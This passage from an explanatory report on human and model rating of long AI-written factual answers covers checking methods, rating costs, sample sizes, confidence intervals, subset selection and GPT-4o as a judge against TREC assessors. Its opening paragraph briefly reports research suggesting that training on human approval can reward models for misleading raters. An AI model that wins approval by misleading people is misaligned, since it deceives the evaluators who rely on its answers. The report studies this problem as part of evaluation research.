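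They tested only one of the original set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. But Wen and colleagues' results are now only weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, especially when a model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

The study's finding about people is more robust, because it doesn't depend on how the model came to argue well. Motivated readers with the source in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Lack of time was probably a large part of the problem. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had time to read only about a fifth of a story, so access to it probably didn't help them much.

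### Checking the evidence or searching the web

There are two basic ways to organise the check. In closed checking, raters see only the evidence that comes with an answer, as in the GopherCite study. In open checking, they may search for other sources. The two methods catch different errors:

| Problem | Closed checking | Open checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The quotation leaves out part of the answer | Catches it | May miss it if another page fills the gap |
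| The answer is right but its evidence is weak | Rejects the answer | Accepts the answer |
| The source is a joke or a novel | Catches it only if the quotation or title makes this clear | Usually catches it |
| The source is wrong or out of date | Misses it unless the rater happens to know | Catches it if better sources are easy to find |
| The quotation is cherry-picked | Misses it | Catches it if the rater looks for opposing evidence |
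| The answer is true but no short quotation shows it | Rejects the answer | Can accept it after more research |

Closed checking is the right way to test whether a system's citations are useful to readers. Open checking is closer to a test of truth, but a search can return the same misconception that led to the model's error, and searching cannot settle a question on which experts disagree.

Raters must also actually search. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the workers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. The workers had to look for seven kinds of error in each of two answers, and the pay rates suggest that a typical pair took less than three minutes, which left little time to look anything up. Many may have relied on their impressions, even though the instructions called for open checking. Proper open checking takes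 longer, so it costs more.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* gives some idea of how much a web search can help a judge. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) created pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Human annotators called 18% of the comparisons a tie and chose the answer without planted errors in 76.8% of the rest, so they identified it in about 63% of all cases. The researchers compared results with and without search only for model judges. Search raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%, but that of a judge with much more detailed instructions only from 78% to 80%. Searching seems to help most when the judge would otherwise rely on a general impression, as hurried raters are also likely to do.

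The search tool raters use may matter too. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' tasks included evaluating sources. Those with enough time were better at judging whether sources were trustworthy. Within that group, however, participants who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on this task, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The effect was modest, and the researchers advise caution. Still, an open check may be less useful if raters put the question to a chatbot and accept its choice of sources.

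Researchers can combine the two methods by having raters first judge whether the quotation supports the answer, then search and record separately whether the answer is true. The order matters because a rater who has already found the fact elsewhere may overlook that the quotation doesn't contain it. "Castleford" would count as true but unsupported, and a claim from an outdated web page as supported but false.

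## What does human rating cost, and where does the money go?

Rating every answer twice, first against its quotation and then against the web, doubles the number of ratings, and the web search makes the second one slower. Whether a study can afford this depends on a handful of quantities:

cost = (questions × systems × ratings per answer × time per rating × hourly pay) / share of ratings kept + training and checking

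The quantities in the bracket multiply, so testing two systems instead of one raises the cost as much as doubling the raters' pay. The formula divides by the share of ratings kept because researchers also pay for ratings they discard. If they keep 80%, they must buy 125 ratings for every 100 they use. Training and checking are a separate term because some of that work, such as writing instructions and running a pilot, costs about the same for 100 answers as for 1,000.

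### How long a rating takes

Time per rating is hard to guess in advance. Rashkin and colleagues timed their annotators in Hyderabad at three stages. For 200 answers from one system, with five ratings each, their averages give these totals:

| Stage | Conversational answer | 1,000 ratings | News summary | 1,000 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, with written reasons | 375 seconds | 104 hours | 687 seconds | 191 hours |
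| Start of production | 137 seconds | 38 hours | 308 seconds | 86 hours |
| End of production | 73 seconds | 20 hours | 264 seconds | 73 hours |

At an assumed $30 an hour, rating the conversational answers would cost about $3,130 at pilot speed, $1,140 at early production speed and $610 at the final speed.

After the pilot, annotators no longer had to explain each rating in writing, and they knew the task better. Rashkin and colleagues think most of the time saved came from dropping the explanations, but the timings don't show how much each change contributed. The later drop from 137 to 73 seconds probably came from practice. The annotators' project lead, judging by the team's own standard, still approved 97% of the conversational ratings sampled in the last round, so there is little sign that speed made the annotators careless.

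For planning a new study, the 38-hour figure is safer than the 73-second average, though it may still be too low for complete beginners. The 73-second average comes from a stage with more than 4,000 tasks, and the annotators had worked on related conversational tasks before the study began. If nine people shared the 1,000 ratings in the example, each would have only about 111 to practise on. The averages also include answers that annotators rejected as unclear before opening the source, which presumably took less time, so answers from a system that always writes clearly could take longer to rate.

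News summaries took 3.6 times as long as conversational answers, even at the end, probably because annotators had a whole article to search.

### From 10 cents a fact to $7.50 a claim

Published prices vary far more than these timings. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, paid $2 per paragraph for labelling about 21 short facts. The raters were three freelancers with fact-checking experience. They labelled biographies in which a language model mixes up people who share a name, for instance by giving a swimmer called Dick Hanley the date of death of another Dick Hanley, known for American football.

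Song and colleagues paid graduate students $1.50 for each answer they judged, and two students judged each answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 to check each claim. The claims came from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Checking all 1,952 claims in 170 answers cost $14,632, or about $86 per answer.

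| | Chiang and Lee | Song and colleagues | Niwa and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $2 per paragraph | $3 per answer | $7.50 per claim |
| Evidence supplied | Wikipedia pages of people with the same name | Documents that the answer cites | Up to ten web pages per claim |
| Number of ratings | One for most paragraphs | Two | Three |
| Time per rating | 3 to 5 minutes | About 10 minutes in the qualifying test | About 3 minutes |
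| Hourly rate | $24 to $40 | About $9 in the qualifying test | About $50, paid to a contractor |

Chiang and Lee paid about 10 cents per fact, so one of Niwa and colleagues' claims cost nearly 80 times as much. Each claim got three ratings instead of one, which accounts for a factor of three. If a paragraph typically took four minutes, a higher hourly rate accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and time accounts for the remaining factor of 16, since raters spent three minutes on a claim and 11 seconds on a fact.

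Most of that difference probably comes from how raters had to work with the evidence. All the facts in a biography concern one person, or a few people with the same name, so a rater could read a Wikipedia page once and then check each fact. Niwa and colleagues' raters got a separate set of pages for each claim. They also had to record which page they relied on and copy the passage that settled the claim.

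The more expensive labels are more certain, but it is hard to tell by how much. Chiang and Lee used two raters for only 10% of the paragraphs, and these raters agreed on 74% to 85% of facts, depending on which model wrote them. Three ratings for every paragraph would have raised the cost from about $660 to $1,800. Niwa and colleagues asked two more annotators to relabel 50 claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. But these annotators saw the passage the original raters had chosen, so their agreement is weak evidence that the original raters had found the right page.

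Song and colleagues' price is low because they paid little per hour. They paid students $15 for a qualifying test of ten answers, which took about 100 minutes. The students probably got faster with practice, but at Chiang and Lee's rates, ten minutes of work would have cost $4 to $7 instead of $1.50. The $50 an hour in the last column went to an annotation company, which has overheads, so the workers presumably earned less.

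Specialists can cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites another study's figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, it would cost $75 to have three oncologists spend three minutes each on a claim, and the 38 hours in the earlier example would cost $19,000. The $500 rate is an upper limit, not a typical price, but some oncology tasks take several hours each.

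### Paying for ratings that nobody uses

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, shows how much discarded work can raise the cost of rating. Participants judged language rather than facts, reading Reddit comments and deciding whether "they" referred to a group, one specific person or no one in particular. Forty-one crowd workers who said they had English language skills each labelled 48 comments, at a nominal cost of $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann kept the work of only 18 (44%), which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, which is more than the crowd workers' nominal cost but less than their cost per 100 usable labels.

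Hartmann first removed workers who scored below chance on comments that could only be understood from the wider Reddit thread, then kept the more accurate half of those left, so the 23 discarded workers weren't necessarily careless. Part of the extra cost therefore comes from picking the best workers. Picking them this way requires an answer key, and researchers without one have to rely on attention checks, which are a weaker filter.

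Hartmann also compares the cost per 100 correct labels, which was lower for the crowd workers ($59.82) than for the students ($85.13). The crowd figure uses the price and accuracy (68.5%) of all the crowd workers, including those Hartmann discarded. Nearly a third of their labels were wrong, and a researcher without a key couldn't tell which. The selected group, almost all crowd workers, averaged 78.5% accuracy and cost $93.33 per 100 usable labels, or about $119 per 100 correct ones. The students were therefore cheaper on a like-for-like basis, but there were only seven of them, and their higher accuracy (80.8%) could be due to chance.

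The share of raters who pass attention checks also varies widely between studies. If researchers pay raters who fail as well as those who pass, GopherCite's pass rate of about 85% adds about 18% to the price of a usable rating. At the hotel study's 24% pass rate, a usable rating would cost about four times the nominal price.

### Cheaper ways to rate the same questions

Apart from rating fewer questions, most ways to save money give raters less to read. GopherCite's raters read a quotation instead of a whole web page. Rating a conversational answer took 73 seconds and rating a news summary took 264, which gives a rough idea of how much time short evidence can save, although the summaries were also longer. But raters who see only a quotation miss its context, such as a next sentence that contradicts it.

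Researchers can also stop asking annotators to explain their ratings in writing, but these explanations helped Rashkin and colleagues find where annotators had misunderstood the instructions. Asking for them only in the pilot was a good compromise, because the pilot's 75 conversational tasks took less than eight hours in total and the corrected instructions then applied to thousands of ratings. Without written explanations, though, misunderstandings that arise after the pilot are harder to spot.

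The TREC 2024 RAG Track saved money by having assessors judge only the first passage cited for each sentence. Thakur and colleagues preferred this to checking more citations on fewer topics. Even then, the track could afford to judge only 36 topics and at most two submissions from each group in each task, which took 10,907 judgements. Reading each passage once, at an ordinary pace of roughly 20 to 40 seconds per passage, would take about 60 to 120 hours. If sentences had three citations on average, checking them all would have reduced the number of topics to about 12.

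Covering more topics was probably the right choice for comparing systems, because a few unusual questions then have less influence on the ranking. But it can underrate sentences that combine several sources. In one answer, a sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer cites three passages for their 11-year age gap, his reputation and her feeling that she was taken advantage of. The assessor found only partial support in the first passage, and under the track's rules nobody checked whether the other two supported the rest.

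Niwa and colleagues saved time by letting raters stop as soon as a page settled the claim, so a rater who found support on the first page could miss a contradiction on the fourth. The researchers also left out PDF files, because documents with dozens of pages would have made the work too expensive. Official reports are often PDFs, so with these files raters might have settled some of the 29% of claims they labelled "not enough information".

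A more drastic option is to check only the claims that directly answer the question. These made up about a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' study, so checking them alone would have cut the rating bill by roughly three quarters but missed 180 of the 250 false claims. That may be acceptable in a study of whether systems get the main point right, but not in one of whether readers can rely on everything in an answer.

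When three raters vote yes or no on each answer, researchers can save money by asking for the third rating only when the first two differ. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a source supports a conversational answer. At that rate, each answer needs an average of 2.11 ratings instead of 3, a saving of 30%. The majority labels stay exactly the same, and researchers lose only the distinction between unanimous and two-to-one votes.

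### What raters earn, and what happens when they hurry

Advertised pay for this kind of work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The roles include AI training work other than rating answers and may require different qualifications, so these figures don't show how much pay differs for the same job.

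Raters may also earn less than the advertised rate. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers and an advocacy group, lists unpaid training and unpaid waiting for work among the problems of US data workers. Someone who is paid $30 an hour for six hours and spends two more on unpaid training and waiting averages $22.50 an hour. The report also lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for evaluating work. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, so their report is stronger evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

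Many people who do this work are well educated. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. But a doctorate in history is little help with a question about drug doses. A rater who doesn't know the subject needs more time to understand the evidence, so a time limit set for specialists may be too short.

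Paying raters per item encourages them to hurry, even without a time limit. At $2 per paragraph, one of Chiang and Lee's raters would earn $40 an hour by spending three minutes on each, but only $24 by spending five.

Raters who hurry can make a score too low by raising false alarms like those in the hotel study, or too high by missing errors in confidently worded answers. The effect is probably larger for long answers and long sources, so it could also change which of two systems scores higher.

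Paying raters by the hour removes part of the incentive to rush, and recording how long each rating takes helps find the worst cases. A 1,000-character passage takes about 40 seconds to read, so a rater who gives a verdict after ten seconds has at best skimmed it. Researchers can discard such ratings, but each rating they keep then costs more, so fast work saves less money than it seems to.

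## How small can the test subset be, and how should it be chosen?

Rating fewer questions is the most direct way to cut the cost of paid raters. GopherCite's two main scores come from only 236 questions. Menick and colleagues used these small test subsets partly to save money, but they also removed questions for other reasons, some of which affect what the scores measure.

### How GopherCite's subsets shrank

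For Natural Questions, the researchers started with the validation set, which is separate from the training data. They dropped any question if it, its answer or its Wikipedia page also appeared in the training set, because a model can answer from memory if it was trained on the same material. They also required the answer key to include both a short and a long answer. These filters left 307 questions.

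Raters could skip questions, so some answers never got a rating. To compare all systems on the same questions, the researchers kept only the 115 of 307 questions for which every system had a rated answer.

Even a low skip rate can lose that many questions. The published comparison covers 11 sets of answers, including the human-written ones and those with deliberately bad evidence. If each answer had a 91.5% chance of being rated, independently of the others, only 38% of questions would have all 11 ratings (0.915^11), close to the 37% that survived. At that rate, comparing the systems two at a time would have kept about 84% of the questions for each pair. Skips were probably not independent, since a confusing question may be skipped whichever system answers it, but the rule still discards more questions with each system added.

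For ELI5, the researchers removed three kinds of question:

- those whose top Reddit answer had no link, because they wanted human answers with evidence to compare with GopherCite's
- those for which a search returned the ELI5 forum itself, because GopherCite could then have copied a human answer
- those whose top answer was much longer or shorter than GopherCite's answers usually were (outside the 5th to 95th percentile)

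They drew 150 of the remaining questions at random, and 121 of these had ratings for every system.

### Filters change the difficulty

Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their ELI5 filters affect difficulty. A question that someone answered with a link and at moderate length is more likely to be clear and to have an answer that a web page can support. This should raise GopherCite's supported-and-plausible rate. The filters also select better human answers, which makes it harder for GopherCite's answers to be preferred to Reddit's. So for ELI5 as a whole, the 66.9% supported-and-plausible rate is probably too high and the 42.9% preference rate is probably too low.

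The Natural Questions filters have opposing effects on difficulty, and the net effect is unknown. Removing overlap with the training data makes the test harder, and the remaining questions may also concern more obscure subjects, because popular Wikipedia pages are more likely to have appeared in training. Requiring both a short and a long answer makes the test easier, because it excludes questions that the annotators couldn't answer from the page.

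Skipping is harder to defend than either filter, because nobody chose which questions it would remove. Raters may have skipped questions that were badly worded, or answers whose evidence was long or technical. If GopherCite had passed on only 70% of the 192 missing questions, its rate on all 307 would have been about 74% instead of 80%. If raters skipped mainly out of boredom, the missing questions may have been no harder than the rest. Researchers can easily check this by asking raters why they skip and sending the skipped items to someone else.

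### How wide is the margin of error?

Even a perfectly random subset gives a score that depends partly on which questions it happens to contain. Menick and colleagues report this uncertainty as a 90% confidence interval, with a margin on each side of the score:

margin = 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of questions that passed and n is the number of questions. Each question counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the variance of one result (a measure of spread) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a random subset's score and the score on all such questions. If scores follow a bell curve, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard errors of the centre.

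For p = 0.80 and n = 115, the standard error is 3.7 points and the margin is 6.1, so the 90% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. Many researchers prefer a 95% interval, which uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 1.645 and widens the margin to 7.3 points.

| Questions | 90% margin around a score of 80% |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 9.3 points |
| 115 | 6.1 points |
| 307 | 3.8 points |
| 480 | 3.0 points |
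| 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 4,330 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The skipped ratings widened the margin considerably, since a full set of 307 would have given a margin of 3.8 points.

The formula fails for very small subsets and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a system passes all 20 questions, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but a system with a true pass rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in 20.

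The margin also accounts only for random variation in sampling questions like those that passed the filters. It doesn't account for the effect of the filters or for the raters as a group being too lenient.

### Thousands of labels can come from a few questions

The calculation assumes that observations are independent, which is often untrue when raters judge sentences or claims. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this matters on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions about it. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34.

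Similar errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A large number of labels can make a result look more precise than it is if they come from few topics. For the TREC RAG Track, Thakur and colleagues collected 6,742 labels from people working without a model's help, but these covered only 22 of the 36 topics judged in 2024. If the labels were independent, the share with full support (41%) would have a standard error of only 0.6 percentage points. But answers are harder to support on some topics than on others. If the share varied between topics with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, 22 topics would give a standard error of about 3.2 points, and judging more sentences on each topic would hardly reduce it.

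### Comparing systems on the same questions

Menick and colleagues' best score on Natural Questions, 80.0%, came from a version of GopherCite trained to imitate answers that raters had approved. A version trained further with reinforcement learning scored 74.8%. The difference is six questions out of 115 (92 passes versus 86).

The separate intervals overlap (80.0 ± 6.1 and 74.8 ± 6.7), but that doesn't settle whether the difference is real. Both versions answered the same questions, so an unusually easy subset would have raised both scores. A paired analysis removes this shared luck by looking at the difference on each question. Questions on which both versions pass or both fail contribute nothing to the difference, so the precision depends on how often only one of them passes:

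| Questions on which only one version passes | Split | 90% margin around the 5.2-point difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 23 to 17 | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 13 to 7 | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 4.0 points |

The 40 in the top row is about what two unrelated systems with these scores would produce, so pairing gains nothing there. In the bottom row, the same six-question difference is fairly good evidence that one version is better. Readers can't tell from the two published percentages which row applies, so researchers should also publish the split.

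By Miller's general formula, if the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r across questions, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, the same effect as doubling the number of questions. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but that seems to be an arithmetic error.) Pairing takes no extra work, as long as researchers keep the result for each question.

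Pairing doesn't remove all the luck from a comparison, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Deciding the number of questions in advance

A power analysis uses the same quantities before the study starts. Researchers choose the smallest difference they care about, how often they will tolerate a false alarm, and how often they want to detect a real difference. They then solve for the number of questions.

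Suppose that they want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, with a 10% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If only one of the two systems passes on about 17% of questions, as in the middle row of the table:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.171 / 0.05² ≈ 420 questions

The 1.645 comes from the 10% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.171 is the variance of the difference on a single question. If each system answered different questions, researchers would need about 860 questions per system. With GopherCite's 115 shared questions, they would detect a real five-point difference only about 36% of the time.

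A small subset is enough to detect a large difference. Having the reward model choose among 64 answers raised GopherCite's rate by almost 30 points, and a test with about 30 questions would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, even without pairing. So 115 questions were more than enough to show that choosing among many answers helps, but far too few to rank versions that differ by a few points.

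Mei and colleagues found that researchers rarely do this calculation for human ratings. The problem is older than current language models. *evalci* cites research from 2020 showing that many standard language test sets were too small to support the differences that papers claimed.

### More questions or more raters?

Once researchers know how many ratings they can afford, they have to choose between rating many questions once and rating fewer questions several times. If the score is the average of all the ratings, its variance is:

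variance = A/N + B/(NK)

N is the number of questions and K is the number of raters per question. A measures how much the share of raters who would accept the answer varies between questions, and B measures how much raters differ on the same question. Adding raters reduces only the second term.

Take A = 0.10 and B = 0.06, which would fit a score of 80% and raters who agree with each other 88% of the time, close to the 89% that Rashkin and colleagues found for conversational answers. A budget of 600 ratings then gives:

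| Questions | Raters per question | Standard error | 90% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 120 | 5 | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 60 | 10 | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |

With three raters per question, researchers would need 450 questions and 1,350 ratings to match the precision of 600 questions rated once each. If each rating costs the same, one rater per question always gives the most precision for the money in this formula, because a rating of a new question adds information about both questions and raters, while a second rating of the same question adds information only about raters.

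An experiment with real ratings supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating a set of documents once with rating half as many documents twice. Rating more documents once consistently gave more stable rankings of the systems.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. In its simulations, giving each item as many as 100 ratings could make results more reproducible than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items.

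In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that much of the conflict disappears once the purpose of the ratings is clear. They used data from tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe, and simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other. They then varied the number of items and raters to see which combinations revealed the difference.

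When models were scored by how often they matched the majority label, one rater or very few per item usually worked best. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rating for each of 2,500 items, but only 56% of the time with 25 ratings for each of 100 items. When models were scored by how well they predicted the full spread of opinion, for example that 70% of people would call a comment toxic, the best results usually required more than ten raters per item. On every dataset, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough for at least one of the measures, although a smaller difference between the models would require more.

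Korn and Welty (2026), summarising the study in *Building better AI benchmarks*, warn that the usual three to five raters are often not enough. This warning applies when researchers are interested in the disagreement itself, for instance if they want to know what share of readers would accept a source that says "1904" as support for "late 1904". For a score like GopherCite's, which counts the answers that a majority accepts, the study's results favour more questions over more raters.

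In their simulations, Pandita and colleagues could mark any number of models against one set of ratings per item, whereas GopherCite's raters had to judge each system's answer separately. Pandita's team couldn't afford to collect new ratings to test their conclusions, which therefore depend on how well the simulation imitates real raters and models.

### When a second rating is worth buying

**The questions may run out, and adding raters helps only up to a point.** Menick and colleagues had only 307 questions left after filtering, so once they had used them all, they could spend more money only on raters. With A and B as above and 115 questions, the margin is 6.1 points with one rater and 5.3 with three, and it can't fall below 4.9 however many raters are added.

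New questions can also be expensive if experts must write each one or collect the documents for it. In that case, the best number of raters per question is √((B/A) × (cost of a question / cost of a rating)). With the same A and B, three raters are best only if a new question costs 15 times as much as a rating. Questions from an existing benchmark cost almost nothing, although generating and storing the answers costs a little.

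Rater mistakes are a more common reason to collect several ratings per answer, because they can shift the score as well as add noise. If 80% of answers are good and raters misjudge 10% of both good and bad answers, a single rating per answer gives an expected score of 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Adding questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. A majority of three independent raters is wrong 2.8% of the time, which brings the expected score to 78.3%. The improvement is smaller if raters share their mistakes. For an accurate percentage in this example, three raters per answer are better than one, even with a third as many questions. The shift matters less for ranking two systems, because it shrinks the difference between them but doesn't reverse it.

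Researchers also need some repeated ratings to measure agreement. They can get these cheaply by having a random 100 questions rated twice and the rest once. Labels that will train a model or become a public dataset deserve more care, because other people will rely on each label and not just the average.

### Random and stratified subsets

Drawing the subset at random is the simplest method, and it justifies the confidence interval. A random subset can still be unrepresentative, but only by chance, which the interval takes into account.

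The TREC organisers did not have this protection in 2025. Systems answered 105 long questions, and Upadhyay and colleagues report results for 22 that the assessors selected "based on their preference". Letting assessors choose may lead them to work more carefully, because the subjects interest them. But they may also prefer clear questions or familiar subjects, so the average score on these 22 may not hold for all 105. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable because every system answered the same 22, unless some systems are especially good at the kind of question that assessors like.

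Stratified selection divides the questions into groups and draws from each in proportion to its size, which makes the subset less likely to contain too many easy or hard questions by chance. Suppose a system passes 90% of the time on the half of a benchmark that requires short facts, and 60% on the half that requires explanations. A random draw of 120 questions might contain 70 easy ones and 50 hard ones, whereas a stratified draw contains 60 of each and estimates the overall pass rate as precisely as a random draw of about 136. The gain is modest because most of the variation lies within the groups, but grouping questions by type or subject takes little work.

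Researchers sometimes draw the same number of questions from each group, even when the groups differ in size, so that they can report on each one separately. To get an overall score, they then have to weight each group's result by its share of the benchmark. For example, if 80% of the benchmark asks for short facts, and a system gets 90% of those questions right and 60% of the rest, its overall score is 84%. The unweighted average of the two groups would be 75%.

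### Choosing the most informative questions

A random subset wastes some ratings on questions that all the systems answer equally well, which don't help to compare them. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested ways to avoid this. They had human scores for complete sets of translations and news summaries, so they could check how closely a ranking of systems based on a subset matched the ranking based on all the items.

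They selected items with the help of automatic scores or the systems' outputs. The table shows how many items each method needed to match a random subset of 100:

| Items selected | Translation | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic scores rank the systems as they do on the whole set | 71 | 71 |
| The systems' outputs differ most from each other | 77 | 89 |
| Automatic scores vary most between systems | 81 | 83 |
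| Automatic scores are lowest, so the items are probably hardest | 85 | 74 |

The best method reduced the number of ratings by nearly 30%, but random selection also performed well. In a translation test with equal numbers of items from each subject area, the best method scored 93.2% on the researchers' measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 91.3% for random subsets.

Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing the hardest items, despite the savings in the table. Hard items tend to take raters longer, so a smaller subset may not be much cheaper. Picking questions that were hard for one system also puts that system at an unfair disadvantage against any system whose answers weren't used for the selection. When the researchers predicted difficulty from the source text, without seeing any translations, they needed 107 items chosen this way to match 100 random ones.

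The savings also depend on a good automatic score. Selecting items with scores that count matching words or characters worked no better than selecting at random, and sometimes worse. This is a serious obstacle for long answers without a key, where word-overlap scores are especially poor. Researchers would probably need a model judge to select the questions. Zouhar and colleagues tested two tasks, neither of which was question answering.

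### Why an informative subset can give the wrong average

A subset can rank systems correctly and still give misleading percentages. Imagine 1,000 questions with these results for two systems:

| Result | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Both pass | 700 |
| Only system A passes | 120 |
| Only system B passes | 80 |
| Both fail | 100 |

On the full set, A scores 82% and B scores 78%. If researchers could somehow pick only the 200 questions on which the systems differ, A would score 60% and B 40%. The order would still be right, but both scores would be far too low and the gap would grow from four points to 20.

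The true gap is easy to calculate in this example. The systems differ by 20 points on a fifth of the questions and score the same on the rest, so the overall gap is four points. But their overall scores can't be calculated without rating some of the other 800 questions. In practice, researchers don't know in advance where systems differ, and wrong guesses distort the estimated gap as well as the scores.

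A test subset can favor informative questions without biasing the score on average if every question has some chance of selection and each result is weighted by one divided by that chance. A question with a 50% chance then counts twice, and one with a 10% chance counts ten times. But a few results with large weights can make the score very noisy, so informative selection is better for ranking systems than for reporting how good one system is.

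### Metric Match

Sometimes researchers accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. Unell and colleagues do so in *Metric Match*, which estimates how closely a model judge's scores follow people's. Normally this requires people to rate a random sample of items that the judge has also rated. Metric Match chooses the sample more carefully:

1. Have the model judge and several other language models score every item.
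2. Calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models on the whole set.
3. Draw 20 random subsets and repeat the calculation on each.
4. Keep the subset whose result is closest to the result for the whole set, and have people rate only those items.

The method assumes that a subset typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues tested it on 15 sets of human ratings with five different judges, using 5 to 50 human-rated items out of 300. It reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy by 32.5%, compared with random selection. It also did better than a stratified sample with equal numbers of items at each level of the judge's scores.

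Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons when errors were averaged over 40 repetitions, but in only 53.8% of single repetitions. The second figure is closer to a research team's situation, because a team usually draws one subset and would notice little advantage over random selection. Averaging over many draws reveals a small advantage that is hard to see in one. The advantage was largest for the smallest samples, and with 50 items the method won about half of the single repetitions.

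The savings can still be worthwhile when ratings are expensive. In a medical example, Metric Match needed 25 ratings where random selection needed 50. At five minutes per rating and $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67. With ordinary raters at $30 an hour, it would save $62.50, which may not cover the cost of setting up the extra models.

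## Can a language model replace the raters or reduce how many are needed?

Metric Match helps researchers test a model judge on a few rated items before they use it to label the rest. Model judges are attractive mostly because they are cheap. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) paid crowd workers $572 for 1,200 labels, about 48 cents each, and estimate that labels from language models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how good the labels are. TREC allows a large direct comparison because its trained assessors and a model judged the same sentences against the same passages.

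### GPT-4o against the TREC assessors

Thakur and colleagues collected 10,907 human labels on 45 submissions and 36 topics, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label the same items. GPT-4o saw one sentence and one passage at a time and labeled the support as full, partial or none, without explaining why. Human assessors worked from scratch on 22 of the topics and saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own on the other 14.

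When assessors worked from scratch, the two sides gave the same label 56% of the time. From the overall counts, chance alone would produce about 34%, so kappa is roughly 0.33. The table shows each combination as a share of all 6,742 labels:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
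| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

Most disagreements were by one step. GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessors in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. With half credit for partial support, the systems' citations scored 64% on GPT-4o's labels and 53% on the assessors' labels.

Yet GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the systems in much the same order. Thakur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.79, so GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on which system was better for about nine pairs in ten. Each system's score averages many sentences, so random mistakes largely cancel out. As with lenient raters, scoring every system too high by the same amount doesn't change the order either.

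### Who was right when they disagreed?

The 56% would be a verdict on GPT-4o only if the assessors were always right. To check, the researchers drew about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch:

| | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent person matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Matched the assessor | 31% | 37% |
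| Matched neither | 18% | 11% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Kappa with the assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

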